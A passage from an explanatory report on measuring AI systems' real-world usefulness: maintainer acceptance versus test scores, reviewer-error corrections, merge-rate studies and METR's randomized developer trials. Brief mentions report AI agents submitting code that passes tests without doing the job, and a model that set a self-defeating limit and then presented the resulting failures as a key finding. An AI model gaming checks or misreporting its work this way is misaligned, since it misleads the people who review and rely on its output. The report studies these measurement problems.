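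The reasons for rejection shifted from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without doing the job. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet in the share of changes that maintainers would merge, but many of its changes failed only on code quality, where its predecessor's had failed the tests. The acceptance rate doesn't capture this shift, but a maintainer who had to repair the code would have noticed it, because rewriting a clumsy function is usually quicker than finding out why a function doesn't work.

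The gap looks even larger when converted into task length. METR estimated how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers' decisions.

When comparing two versions of a model, whether acceptance improves as fast as the test score matters more than the size of the gap between them. METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study therefore gives good evidence that a gap exists but hardly any on whether it is widening.

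METR doesn't claim the gap shows that the agents were incapable of passing review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every pull request. The newest model dates from late 2025. The study favoured the agents in one respect, because METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally insist on.

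### Correcting for reviewers who make mistakes

METR adjusts a model's approval rate by dividing it by the rate at which maintainers approve changes known to be good. If maintainers approve 34% of the model's changes and 68% of the known good ones, METR reports 50%. This adjustment allows for good work that maintainers reject, but assumes that they never approve bad work.

To allow for both mistakes, let $q$ be the share of AI changes that are good enough to merge. Reviewers approve good changes at rate $s$ and bad ones at rate $f$. The approval rate $a$ that one observes is then

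$$a = qs + (1-q)f$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With $f = 0$ it reduces to METR's division. If reviewers wrongly approve 10% of bad work, the estimate becomes $(0.34-0.10)/(0.68-0.10)$, or about 41%:

| Bad work that reviewers approve ($f$) | Estimated share that is good enough ($q$) |
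|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |

In METR's design the effect would be smaller, because the tests had already removed many of the bad changes. If 70% of the changes had passed the tests and reviewers wrongly approved 10% of the bad changes that passed, the estimate would be 47%.

METR has a little evidence on $f$. In a side check, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue for which a valid fix had failed the tests. METR counts this as a test error, but the maintainer could have been wrong instead. Maintainers therefore seem to approve few changes with faults that tests can detect, but we still don't know how often they approve changes with other faults.

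The golden baseline is uncertain too, which METR's margins of error don't reflect. With 47 changes, a 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so an observed 34% could be adjusted to anything from 43% to 63%. Some of the 47 changes may also no longer be good enough, because projects tighten their standards. If maintainers were right to reject some of them by today's rules, the true $s$ is above 0.68 and the adjustment makes the AI systems look better than they are. But some maintainers may have approved code because they recognized that their project had merged it, which would push the baseline up.

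A constant $f$ has little effect on a comparison between two versions of a model. It cancels from the numerator, and a 10-point rise in approvals corresponds to a 15-point rise in good work if $f$ is zero and a 17-point rise if it is 10%. The comparison can mislead if $f$ changes between versions. Suppose a new version writes no better code, so that $q$ stays at 41%, but its bad changes look more convincing and reviewers now approve 20% of them instead of 10%. Approvals rise from 34% to 40%, and METR's division gives a rise in good work from 50% to 59%. A golden baseline can't detect this error because it measures only how reviewers treat good work, but planting known errors in the work of both versions would reveal it.

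### Acceptance of larger jobs

The human fixes in METR's March study averaged about 17 changed lines. In the August 2025 pilot, METR staff found none of an agent's 15 changes fit to merge, and the human fixes averaged more than 500 lines. The staff estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, and 26 minutes for the four changes that had passed the tests.

The pilot's reviewers rejected all four of the changes that passed the tests. The pilot counted missing tests and documentation, which is a better explanation for the rejections than overly strict reviewers. None of the four changes included adequate tests, a flaw METR asked maintainers to ignore in the March study. The pilot had no golden baseline to show whether its reviewers were too strict. But if they had been as noisy as the maintainers in the March study, and all four changes had been good, the chance of rejecting all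 four would have been only about 1%.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the work by the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return any answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

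A model can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still have every client reject its work, because acceptance requires every essential part to be right. If a report has 20 essential requirements and the model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, about one report in 5,500 would meet them all. At 95% per requirement, 36% of reports would, and at 99%, 82% would. Real requirements aren't independent, and clients forgive some faults, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. But the effect may explain why a rubric score can climb for a long time while acceptance stays near zero, and why acceptance can then rise quickly, as it did on the Remote Labor Index in 2026.

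Epoch's zero is also partly a result of which tasks were kept in the test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If tasks are removed once AI can do them, AI will tend to fail the ones that remain. The removed task may be the best evidence of acceptance here, since Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models, nor any of four others, met the standard for employees on the remaining tasks.

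Research is even harder to check with a rubric. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them, and the two papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results.

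These graders knew the problem far better than an ordinary peer reviewer would, and the agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. But two papers is a tiny sample, and someone who has spent months on one approach may grade another harshly. The obvious control would be to give the same question to a second human team and have the same authors grade its work.

### Decisions with consequences

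Maintainers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, accept AI-written pull requests far more often than METR's results would suggest. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates a merge probability of 84.3% for pull requests by Claude and 73.5% for those by OpenAI's Codex.

GitHub merge rates measure something different from METR's study, in which every change that passed the tests went to a maintainer. On GitHub, a developer can ask the agent to try again, repair the code by hand, or drop the change before anyone else sees it. In a small project, the person who asked for the change may also merge it. A high merge rate may reflect good code from the agent, good filtering by the developer, or lax review.

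*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) shows how much the choice of projects matters when studying infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and cloud services. It compares human pull requests with 27,842 "silent" ones, which don't disclose the agent's role, and 10,779 that do. The differences below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

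| | Merged | Difference from human pull requests | Adjusted difference | Difference within the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent agents | 87.4% | +8.5 (2.3) | +6.2 (1.3) | −4.0 (1.2) |
| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | −2.6 (2.5) | −4.2 (1.8) | −10.4 (2.4) |

Silent agents do worse than people in the same project. They look better when compared across all projects, probably because agents do more of their work in projects that merge almost everything. Similarly, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged pull requests created with Claude Code less often than human-written ones by the same authors. That comparison also holds the author's reputation fixed, which matters because reputation strongly affects acceptance. Tsay and colleagues (2014) studied 659,501 pull requests and, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), found that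 an author's earlier dealings with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did.

Within the same project, disclosed agents do about six points worse than undisclosed ones. Maintainers may dislike AI, or developers who disclose an agent may tend to give it more freedom and check less of what it writes. Showing maintainers the same code with and without the label would help separate these explanations.

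The reasons maintainers give for rejections are only partly helpful. *Merged, Not Measured* cites an inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests in which 33% of the rejections had no visible rationale. Where researchers could assign a reason, it often had little to do with quality. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, or failed builds and tests. A duplicate may be excellent code for a change that someone else submitted first. Counting it as a failure is fair when measuring how often an agent's effort was useful, but not when measuring how well the agent writes code.

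There seems to be no public equivalent of the merge rate for freelance work. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork in November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. That is evidence about what clients want to buy, but they post projects before seeing the work, so it doesn't show whether they accept the result. Upwork's records of payments, refunds and requests for revision would be more useful, particularly if they distinguished freelancers who rely heavily on AI from those who don't.

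### Bad work that recipients accept

A recipient can also accept work that is wrong, as the finance director did when she accepted the report with the double-counted revenue. She may even be a worse judge of the arithmetic than the accountant who graded the report, since she commissioned it partly because she didn't have time to do the sums. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor guide to the code's later quality. The maintainers had every reason to care about that quality, but they had to decide before the problems appeared.

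METR points out that open-source projects may also change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. If maintainers get used to verbose code, merge rates will rise even if the models don't improve, and if they get tired of it, merge rates may fall even as the code improves. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites evidence that automated reviewers appear more often on agents' pull requests than on human ones, so a growing share of what looks like acceptance by the recipient may depend on another model's review.

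A firm tracking acceptance over time can guard against some of this by hiding a fixed set of old work in every round of review. The set should include human work that proved sound after a year of use and work that was accepted but later withdrawn. If reviewers approve 70% of the sound work in January and 85% in June, they have become more lenient, and the firm should correct the AI system's approval rate for this before calling any rise progress. Reviewers' decisions on the withdrawn work give a rough estimate of $f$. This estimate will be too low if newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so the firm would also need to track what goes wrong with some of the work it accepts.

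## Randomizing AI use on real tasks

Grades and acceptance rates cannot show whether AI saved a developer time, because nobody sees how long the same developer would have taken without it. Randomly assigning AI use in a field trial solves this problem because the tasks done with AI and those done without it are then similar on average.

The best-known example is METR's trial with experienced open-source developers, which ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes its design and results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the trial the first independent randomized one in the literature it covers.

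### How the trial worked

Sixteen developers took part. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour, and each of them went through the same steps:

1. The developer lists real tasks waiting to be done on the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and splits up long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
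2. The developer forecasts how long each task will take with AI and how long without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI on that task.
4. The developer does the tasks in any order, usually while recording the screen. If the coin flip allows AI, any tool is fine, and so is using none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it on Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
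5. The developer submits the change to the project, makes any corrections that reviewers ask for, and reports the minutes of active work before and after review.

The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR randomly assigned each task to one of these conditions, so every developer worked under both. If METR had instead split the developers into two groups of eight, one unusually slow person could have skewed the result.

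The order of the steps matters because a developer who already knows that AI is available can change what counts as a task. Several earlier studies of real work measured productivity by lines of code or number of pull requests. Both can rise without more work getting done, since AI tends to write wordier code and a developer can split one fix into three pull requests. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines relative to the forecast length of the task when they could use AI. The difference might be chance (p = 0.16), but it would have looked like a gain to anyone counting lines, even though the tasks that allowed AI took longer.

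Even when the task list is fixed in advance, the amount of work in each task can vary. A request to improve error messages can take an hour or a day, and some developers said AI had led them to do more than they otherwise would have. If this explained the longer times, the developers who reported it should have slowed down the most, but they slowed down less than the others. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because it relies on developers noticing that their tasks had grown.

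The project's normal review guarded against developers finishing sooner by handing in worse work, because code written with AI had to meet the same standards as any other code. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections after review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they hadn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Becker and colleagues also saw no obvious drop in quality in the pull requests. Still, the standard is only roughly constant, and the measured time leaves out reviewers' hours and the effects of any bugs that surface later.

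### Turning minutes into a percentage

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as the percentage change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

If $S$ is −50%, tasks take half as long when AI is allowed as when it isn't, and if $S$ is +100%, they take twice as long. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers didn't prompt an AI model on about 16% of the tasks where they were allowed to, and they broke the rule against using AI on about 6% of the tasks where they weren't.

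The simplest estimate divides the average time for tasks done with AI by the average for tasks done without it, which gives a slowdown of 34%. But random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. Adjusting for that 9% difference reduces the estimated slowdown to about 22%.

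METR's main estimate makes this kind of adjustment task by task, with a log-linear regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient $\delta$ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average difference in log time between a task with AI and one without, given the same forecast. The proportional change in time is $S = e^{\beta} - 1$, so the published result of 19% corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.17.

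The forecasts make the estimate more precise because most of the variation in completion times comes from differences in task size. The forecasts can't bias the estimate, because developers made them before the coin flip. Using logarithms treats AI's effect as proportional, so that AI adds more minutes to a long task than to a short one. Logarithms also reduce the influence of a single task that takes ten hours.

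The conversion assumes that AI leaves the spread of the errors $\varepsilon_i$ unchanged. If AI made some tasks very quick and others very slow, the regression would understate the average time with AI. Becker and colleagues checked the errors and found no sign of a problem, and four other estimators gave similar results.

The developers reported their own times, a possible weakness in a study about how badly people judge their own speed. On the tasks that METR had recordings for, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' figures. METR also paid people to label 143 hours of recordings, or 29% of all the hours worked, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the output, and doing nothing visible on screen.

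### What developers believed and what the clock showed

Before the results were known, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict them, and offered to pay more for accurate answers. Everyone got the direction wrong:

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the work | −24% |
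| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the measured effect. The lower end is close to no effect, so the slowdown is only moderately certain. The gap between belief and measurement is much better established, because the believed saving of 20% lies far outside the interval. METR also expected the overestimate to hold in more settings than the slowdown. It considered making the overestimate the headline of its main chart, but decided that this would downplay a real result.

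The average developer needed about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI for a task that would have taken two hours without it, but would have guessed 1 hour 36 minutes.

The measured slowdown comes mostly from times the developers recorded themselves. They could record fairly accurately how long a task had taken, but to estimate how much time AI had saved, they had to imagine doing the task without it, because nobody did the same task both ways. Their estimates after the study also came from a single survey question about all the tasks.

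The developers' judgment had some value, since their forecasts correlated with actual completion times at about 0.6. AI didn't slow them down on roughly the third of tasks where they expected it to help most, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they expected less help. So a firm could probably learn something by asking its staff which tasks AI helps with most, even if it should ignore their estimates of hours saved.

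Nate Rush, one of the study's lead researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial doesn't fully address why the developers felt faster. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which would be easy to mistake for taking less time. They may also have valued the ease for its own sake, since 69% kept using Cursor after the study. This is a reason for caution about treating usage figures as an outcome, because people can keep choosing a tool that slows them down.

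Later surveys contain much larger claims. Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey (METR, 2026) typically believed AI made them three times as fast, though they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. If so, the answers depend partly on what people have read about AI, and two groups with the same real gain could report different gains.

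In October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave an even higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Even if engineers write code 12 times as fast, they may still have to wait for experiments to finish, so their models needn't improve 12 times as fast, and the gap doesn't show that staff exaggerated sixfold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, partly for this reason and partly because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort.

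METR also attributed most of that acceleration to AI, so the 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4. METR now thinks AI probably speeds such developers up more than it did then, although its late-2025 trial couldn't establish by how much.

### Why these developers lost time

The developers were free to ignore AI whenever it wasn't helping, so in principle permission to use it shouldn't have slowed them down at all. Becker and colleagues looked for explanations and found evidence for five of the 20 factors they considered. (The revised paper has 21, because it adds the possibility that heavy AI users declined to take part. The number with supporting evidence is still five.)

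Over-optimism lets the other factors do damage. A developer who expects AI to save a quarter of the time will keep trying it on tasks where it doesn't. One participant described wasting at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the code by hand. Another participant, Quentin Anthony, advises developers to set firm limits on how long they spend interacting with AI models, according to The Decoder (2025). Developers are presumably most likely to waste time when the tool seems one prompt away from a solution.

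Familiarity with the code also seems to matter. Developers lost more time on types of task they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. AI could help a lot where they lacked experience. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

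The tools weren't very reliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they had to read and test many of the others before rejecting them. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and only 4% waiting for it, so faster models alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

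The last two factors are the size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they depend on. Developers complained that AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they had to find and undo. It also lacked background information, for example that a strange-looking line had to stay because older versions of the software depended on it. A maintainer with five years on a project has this knowledge but would struggle to put all of it into a prompt.

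The evidence for these factors varies in quality. METR could examine familiarity by comparing tasks within the trial, though only for the later half of them. For project size and unwritten knowledge, it relied mainly on reports from the developers, who had misjudged whether AI was saving them time. Becker and colleagues warn against putting much weight on any single factor because the trial was too small to test them separately.

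### The main criticisms

Sixteen developers is a small sample, which limits how far the result extends to other people. The number of tasks matters more for measuring the effect on these 16. Becker and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty in several ways. Most gave similar intervals, but resampling developers, and then tasks within each developer, gave a somewhat wider one. Since the published interval starts at 2%, a skeptic could reasonably say that a different 16 developers might have shown no slowdown.

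The results for individuals are far less certain. METR's estimate for the participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up. The participant accepts the overall result but objects to how people generalize from it, and isn't sure that such a wide range contradicts the memory of having been faster. That seems fair, because the trial can show that the developers misjudged their speed on average without showing which of them did.

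Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used other AI tools such as ChatGPT. But inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Developers who already knew it had similar results, leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

There is very little evidence on developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. The published chart shows a speed-up of about 25% for this group, but it includes only one developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including him would bring the group's speed-up to about zero. Much longer practice might still help, particularly with ways of working that the trial hardly covered,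 such as running several agents at once.

Another criticism of METR's trial is that its developers knew the code unusually well and had unusually high standards. METR largely agrees and lists familiarity among the causes of the slowdown. It says the results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The standards matter because AI output that saves time on one project can waste it on another. A startup might save hours by using code that works but lacks tests and documentation, like the agents' code in METR's pilot, but a maintainer has to add what's missing.

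The experiment may have changed how developers worked. They all knew they were in a study of AI, and several said this sometimes led them to overuse it. METR couldn't tell how much this contributed to the slowdown. It also couldn't rule out that developers saved certain tasks for when they had more energy, since they chose the order after random assignment. Selective quitting seems less of a concern, because developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and the slowdown was 21% among those who finished all their tasks.

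### Earlier trials with set exercises

Before METR's trial, researchers usually tested coding assistants by timing developers on an exercise, and the results usually favored AI. Becker and colleagues list three such experiments. Peng and colleagues found that developers with AI were 56% faster, Paradis and colleagues found that they were 21% faster, and Weber and colleagues found that they met 65% more of the task's requirements.

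The tasks probably explain why these results were so much more favourable. Better models can't explain the difference, because two of the three experiments used models weaker than GPT-4 and the third doesn't report its model, while METR's developers had some of the best available in early 2025. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript that passed a set of tests they could see. The model had probably learned from many similar servers online. The instructions contained everything a developer needed to know, and nobody had five years' experience of the code because they were writing it from scratch. The work was finished once the tests passed, even if someone else would have found the code hard to maintain.

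METR changed all of these conditions at once, so its trial can't show which one mattered most. Familiarity may have, because the developers lost less time on unfamiliar tasks within the trial. The standard for finished work may have too, since checking and repairing AI output takes little time when the code only has to pass visible tests. A further trial could separate the two effects by having the same developers work on their own project and a stranger's, with and without AI, and requiring full review for half the tasks.

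These findings don't contradict the earlier experiments, which measured how fast people can finish a small, fully specified program. Some real work is like that, but it would be a mistake to apply the experiments' percentages to a mature project, or METR's 19% to a weekend prototype.

### What follows for graded work

Becker and colleagues say METR's trial is some evidence that AI may be less capable in practice than common benchmarks suggest. People sometimes take it as stronger evidence that both benchmarks and expert grades overstate what AI can do, but the trial did not test expert grades directly, because nobody scored the 246 changes. Graders might have preferred the code written with AI, and they might have been right. If that code was better, it could even have been worth taking 19% longer to produce.

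The trial shows that skilled people can work with AI output for hours, find it useful and sincerely believe it saves them time, even though the job takes longer. A grader who sees only the finished work is in a worse position to judge the time than they were. OpenAI's calculation of time saved on GDPval also leaves out some of the things that took METR's developers time, such as writing prompts and giving up on the AI too late, and to that extent it will tend to be too optimistic.

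To test the grades themselves, researchers would have to alter METR's design in two ways. Maintainers would grade the finished changes without knowing how the developer had made them, and the researchers would randomly assign each task to an older or a newer model instead of to AI or no AI. They could then see whether the model with better grades also saved more time.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. If completion times varied as much as they did in METR's study, the trial would need roughly 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a further 10% cut in time from the newer model. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would come to about $330,000.

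## Keeping a comparison group when people refuse to work without AI

METR's first trial depended on developers who were willing to do about half their tasks without AI. When METR repeated the trial a few months later with newer tools, many developers were no longer willing to do this. This is a problem for field trials in general, because the people who refuse are probably the ones who gain most from AI.

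*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025. It used the same method, in which a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up. The evidence is stronger that something changed after the first trial, in which developers took 19% longer with AI. If the two estimates are independent, a difference as large as the one between that slowdown and the returning developers' 18% reduction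 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much the speedup developers get from AI has grown since early 2025. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but the first, more cautious wording fits the results better.

### How the comparison broke down

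Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to give up AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they withheld some tasks from random assignment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

To see how much this matters, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. The true saving is

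$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 23\%$$

If the developer withholds half of the second group, the trial receives 60 tasks of the first kind and 20 of the second, and measures

$$\frac{60 \times 5\% + 20 \times 50\%}{80} \approx 16\%$$

Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer withholds the tasks before they are assigned. The 16% is a fair estimate for the 80 tasks in the trial but not for the developer's work as a whole.

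The bias can also grow as AI improves. Suppose a newer model saves 70% on the second group, and the developer now withholds 32 of those 40 tasks from the trial instead of 20. The true saving rises to 31%, but the trial measures only 13%. Comparing the two trials would make the newer model look less useful.

A trial could limit this uncertainty by asking developers to log the tasks they withhold and estimate how long each would take without AI. If these tasks made up a fifth of the work and the trial measured a 4% saving on the rest, the overall saving would be between 3% (if AI saved nothing on the withheld tasks) and 23% (if it did them instantly).

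METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that lower pay contributed, but the trial can't separate the two effects because both changed at once. Higher pay might bring some people back, but it could be expensive. In METR's later survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this figure as weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to guess the salaries.

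Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. In the first trial, by contrast, developers left almost equal numbers of tasks unfinished with and without AI. If people give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the average time for the tasks they finish understates how long the work takes without AI, so AI looks less helpful than it is.

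Coding agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions, does other work for an hour, and then checks the result for 15 minutes. The developer's active time falls by 58%, but the job takes 42% longer from start to finish. An employer might care more about the active time, while a customer waiting for the job might care more about the total time. And if the developer spends the waiting hour on one of the trial's no-AI tasks, interruptions from the agent could slow that task and make AI look better than it is.

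Some developers also said that the quality of their work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. A task may then take less time because the developer did less work on it. Others said they had begun to choose the kinds of tasks that suited agents, so the time saved on a task no longer measured how much more valuable their work had become.

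METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, mainly because of the missing developers and tasks. This seems right for time saved, but the size of the bias is unclear. Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help. In the first trial, their expectations were too high on average, but AI did better on the tasks where they expected most from it. The withheld tasks therefore probably have above-average savings, though perhaps smaller than the developers expect. Even if the estimates are a lower bound on time saved, they may not be a lower bound on the value of the work.

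### Designs that ask people to give up less

METR suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People may agree to go without AI for a day even if they wouldn't for months, and researchers can watch more closely whether they follow the rules. But a short trial mostly measures how well people use a tool that is new to them. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared work with and without an agent on two "focus days" in industry. Work with the agent was as good as or better than work without it on both days for only one task, a repetitive piece of coding. The researchers attribute much of this to the developers' inexperience with agents. By the second day, the gap in code quality and readability had narrowed and the gap in functionality had mostly remained, but the trial was too short to show where the improvement would have stopped.

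Even short trials can be out of date by the time they are published. *Lessons from an AI-Sprint* reports on a three-day experiment in which 22 early-career researchers improved manuscripts with or without AI. When the paper appeared, there were stronger models than the ones they had used.

Another option is to give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can withhold the ones they would rather do with AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment that used four tasks and randomly assigned 500 people recruited online to work with or without AI. This design loses the main advantage of a field trial, which is that people do their own real work. The result depends heavily on which tasks the researchers pick, and the participants lack the years of background knowledge that an employee would have. In this experiment, AI graders marked the responses against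 rubrics, so any bias in those graders could affect the measured benefit of AI.

Researchers can also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. A developer then has no reason to hold back particular tasks. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since half of them would have to work entirely without AI. The trial also becomes less precise, because differences between people no longer cancel out. If AI has the same proportional effect on everyone, the number of developers needed for the same precision grows by a factor of

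$$1 + kr$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks per developer and $r$ is the variance between developers divided by the variance between one developer's tasks. METR's second trial had about 14 tasks per developer. If $r$ were 0.25, it would have needed about 257 developers instead of 57.

Large employers can run trials with thousands of developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a randomized trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which found an average productivity gain of 26%, mostly among junior developers. But the trial tested an earlier generation of coding assistants, and keeping thousands of developers from using AI would be much harder now.

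A staggered rollout doesn't require taking a tool away from anyone. A company that plans to give every team a new tool draws lots to decide which teams get it first, then compares them with the teams still waiting. This is probably the easiest design to get a manager to accept. But the comparison ends once everyone has the tool, so it can't measure effects that take longer than the rollout to appear. Waiting teams may also borrow the tool from colleagues or postpone suitable work until they have it, and a manager may be tempted to give the keenest teams early access.

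With randomized encouragement, everyone may use AI, but a random half get something that makes them use it more, such as training or free credits. Researchers divide the difference in the outcome by the difference in use:

$$\text{effect of using AI} = \frac{\text{change in outcome due to encouragement}}{\text{change in AI use due to encouragement}}$$

If training raises the share of tasks done with AI from 60% to 80% and cuts average time by 3%, the estimated time saving from using AI on a task is 3%/0.2, or 15%. This assumes that training affects time only by getting people to use AI on more tasks, which is doubtful if it also teaches them to use AI better. The estimate also applies only to tasks on which training changed whether people used AI. It leaves out tasks that enthusiasts would have done with AI anyway, which are largely the same ones that were missing from METR's trial. Because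 training changes behaviour on only a fifth of tasks, the trial needs about 25 times as many tasks as one in which everybody follows the random assignment.

### Comparing an old model with a new one

The last option is to give everybody AI and randomize which model they get. METR piloted this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), randomly assigning participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster.

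People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This measure counts only the time people spent working, so it leaves out any difference in what the two models cost to run.

This design comes closest to asking whether a round of training helped, because it measures $\Delta Y$, the change in outcome between two versions of a model, in a single trial. With trials of AI against no AI, a developer needs one for each version and has to subtract one result from the other:

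$$\Delta Y = (Y_{\text{new}} - Y_{\text{none}}) - (Y_{\text{old}} - Y_{\text{none}})$$

The two $Y_{\text{none}}$ terms, the outcomes without AI, cancel only if the people, the tasks and the standard of work are the same in both trials. The pool of developers, the projects, the pay and the tools all changed between METR's two trials, so the change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up doesn't isolate the effect of better models. Randomizing between two models at the same time removes $Y_{\text{none}}$ from the calculation, so nobody has to be recruited to work without AI.

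Unlike in a trial of AI against no AI, researchers may also be able to hide which group a participant is in, which would reduce the effect of expectations.

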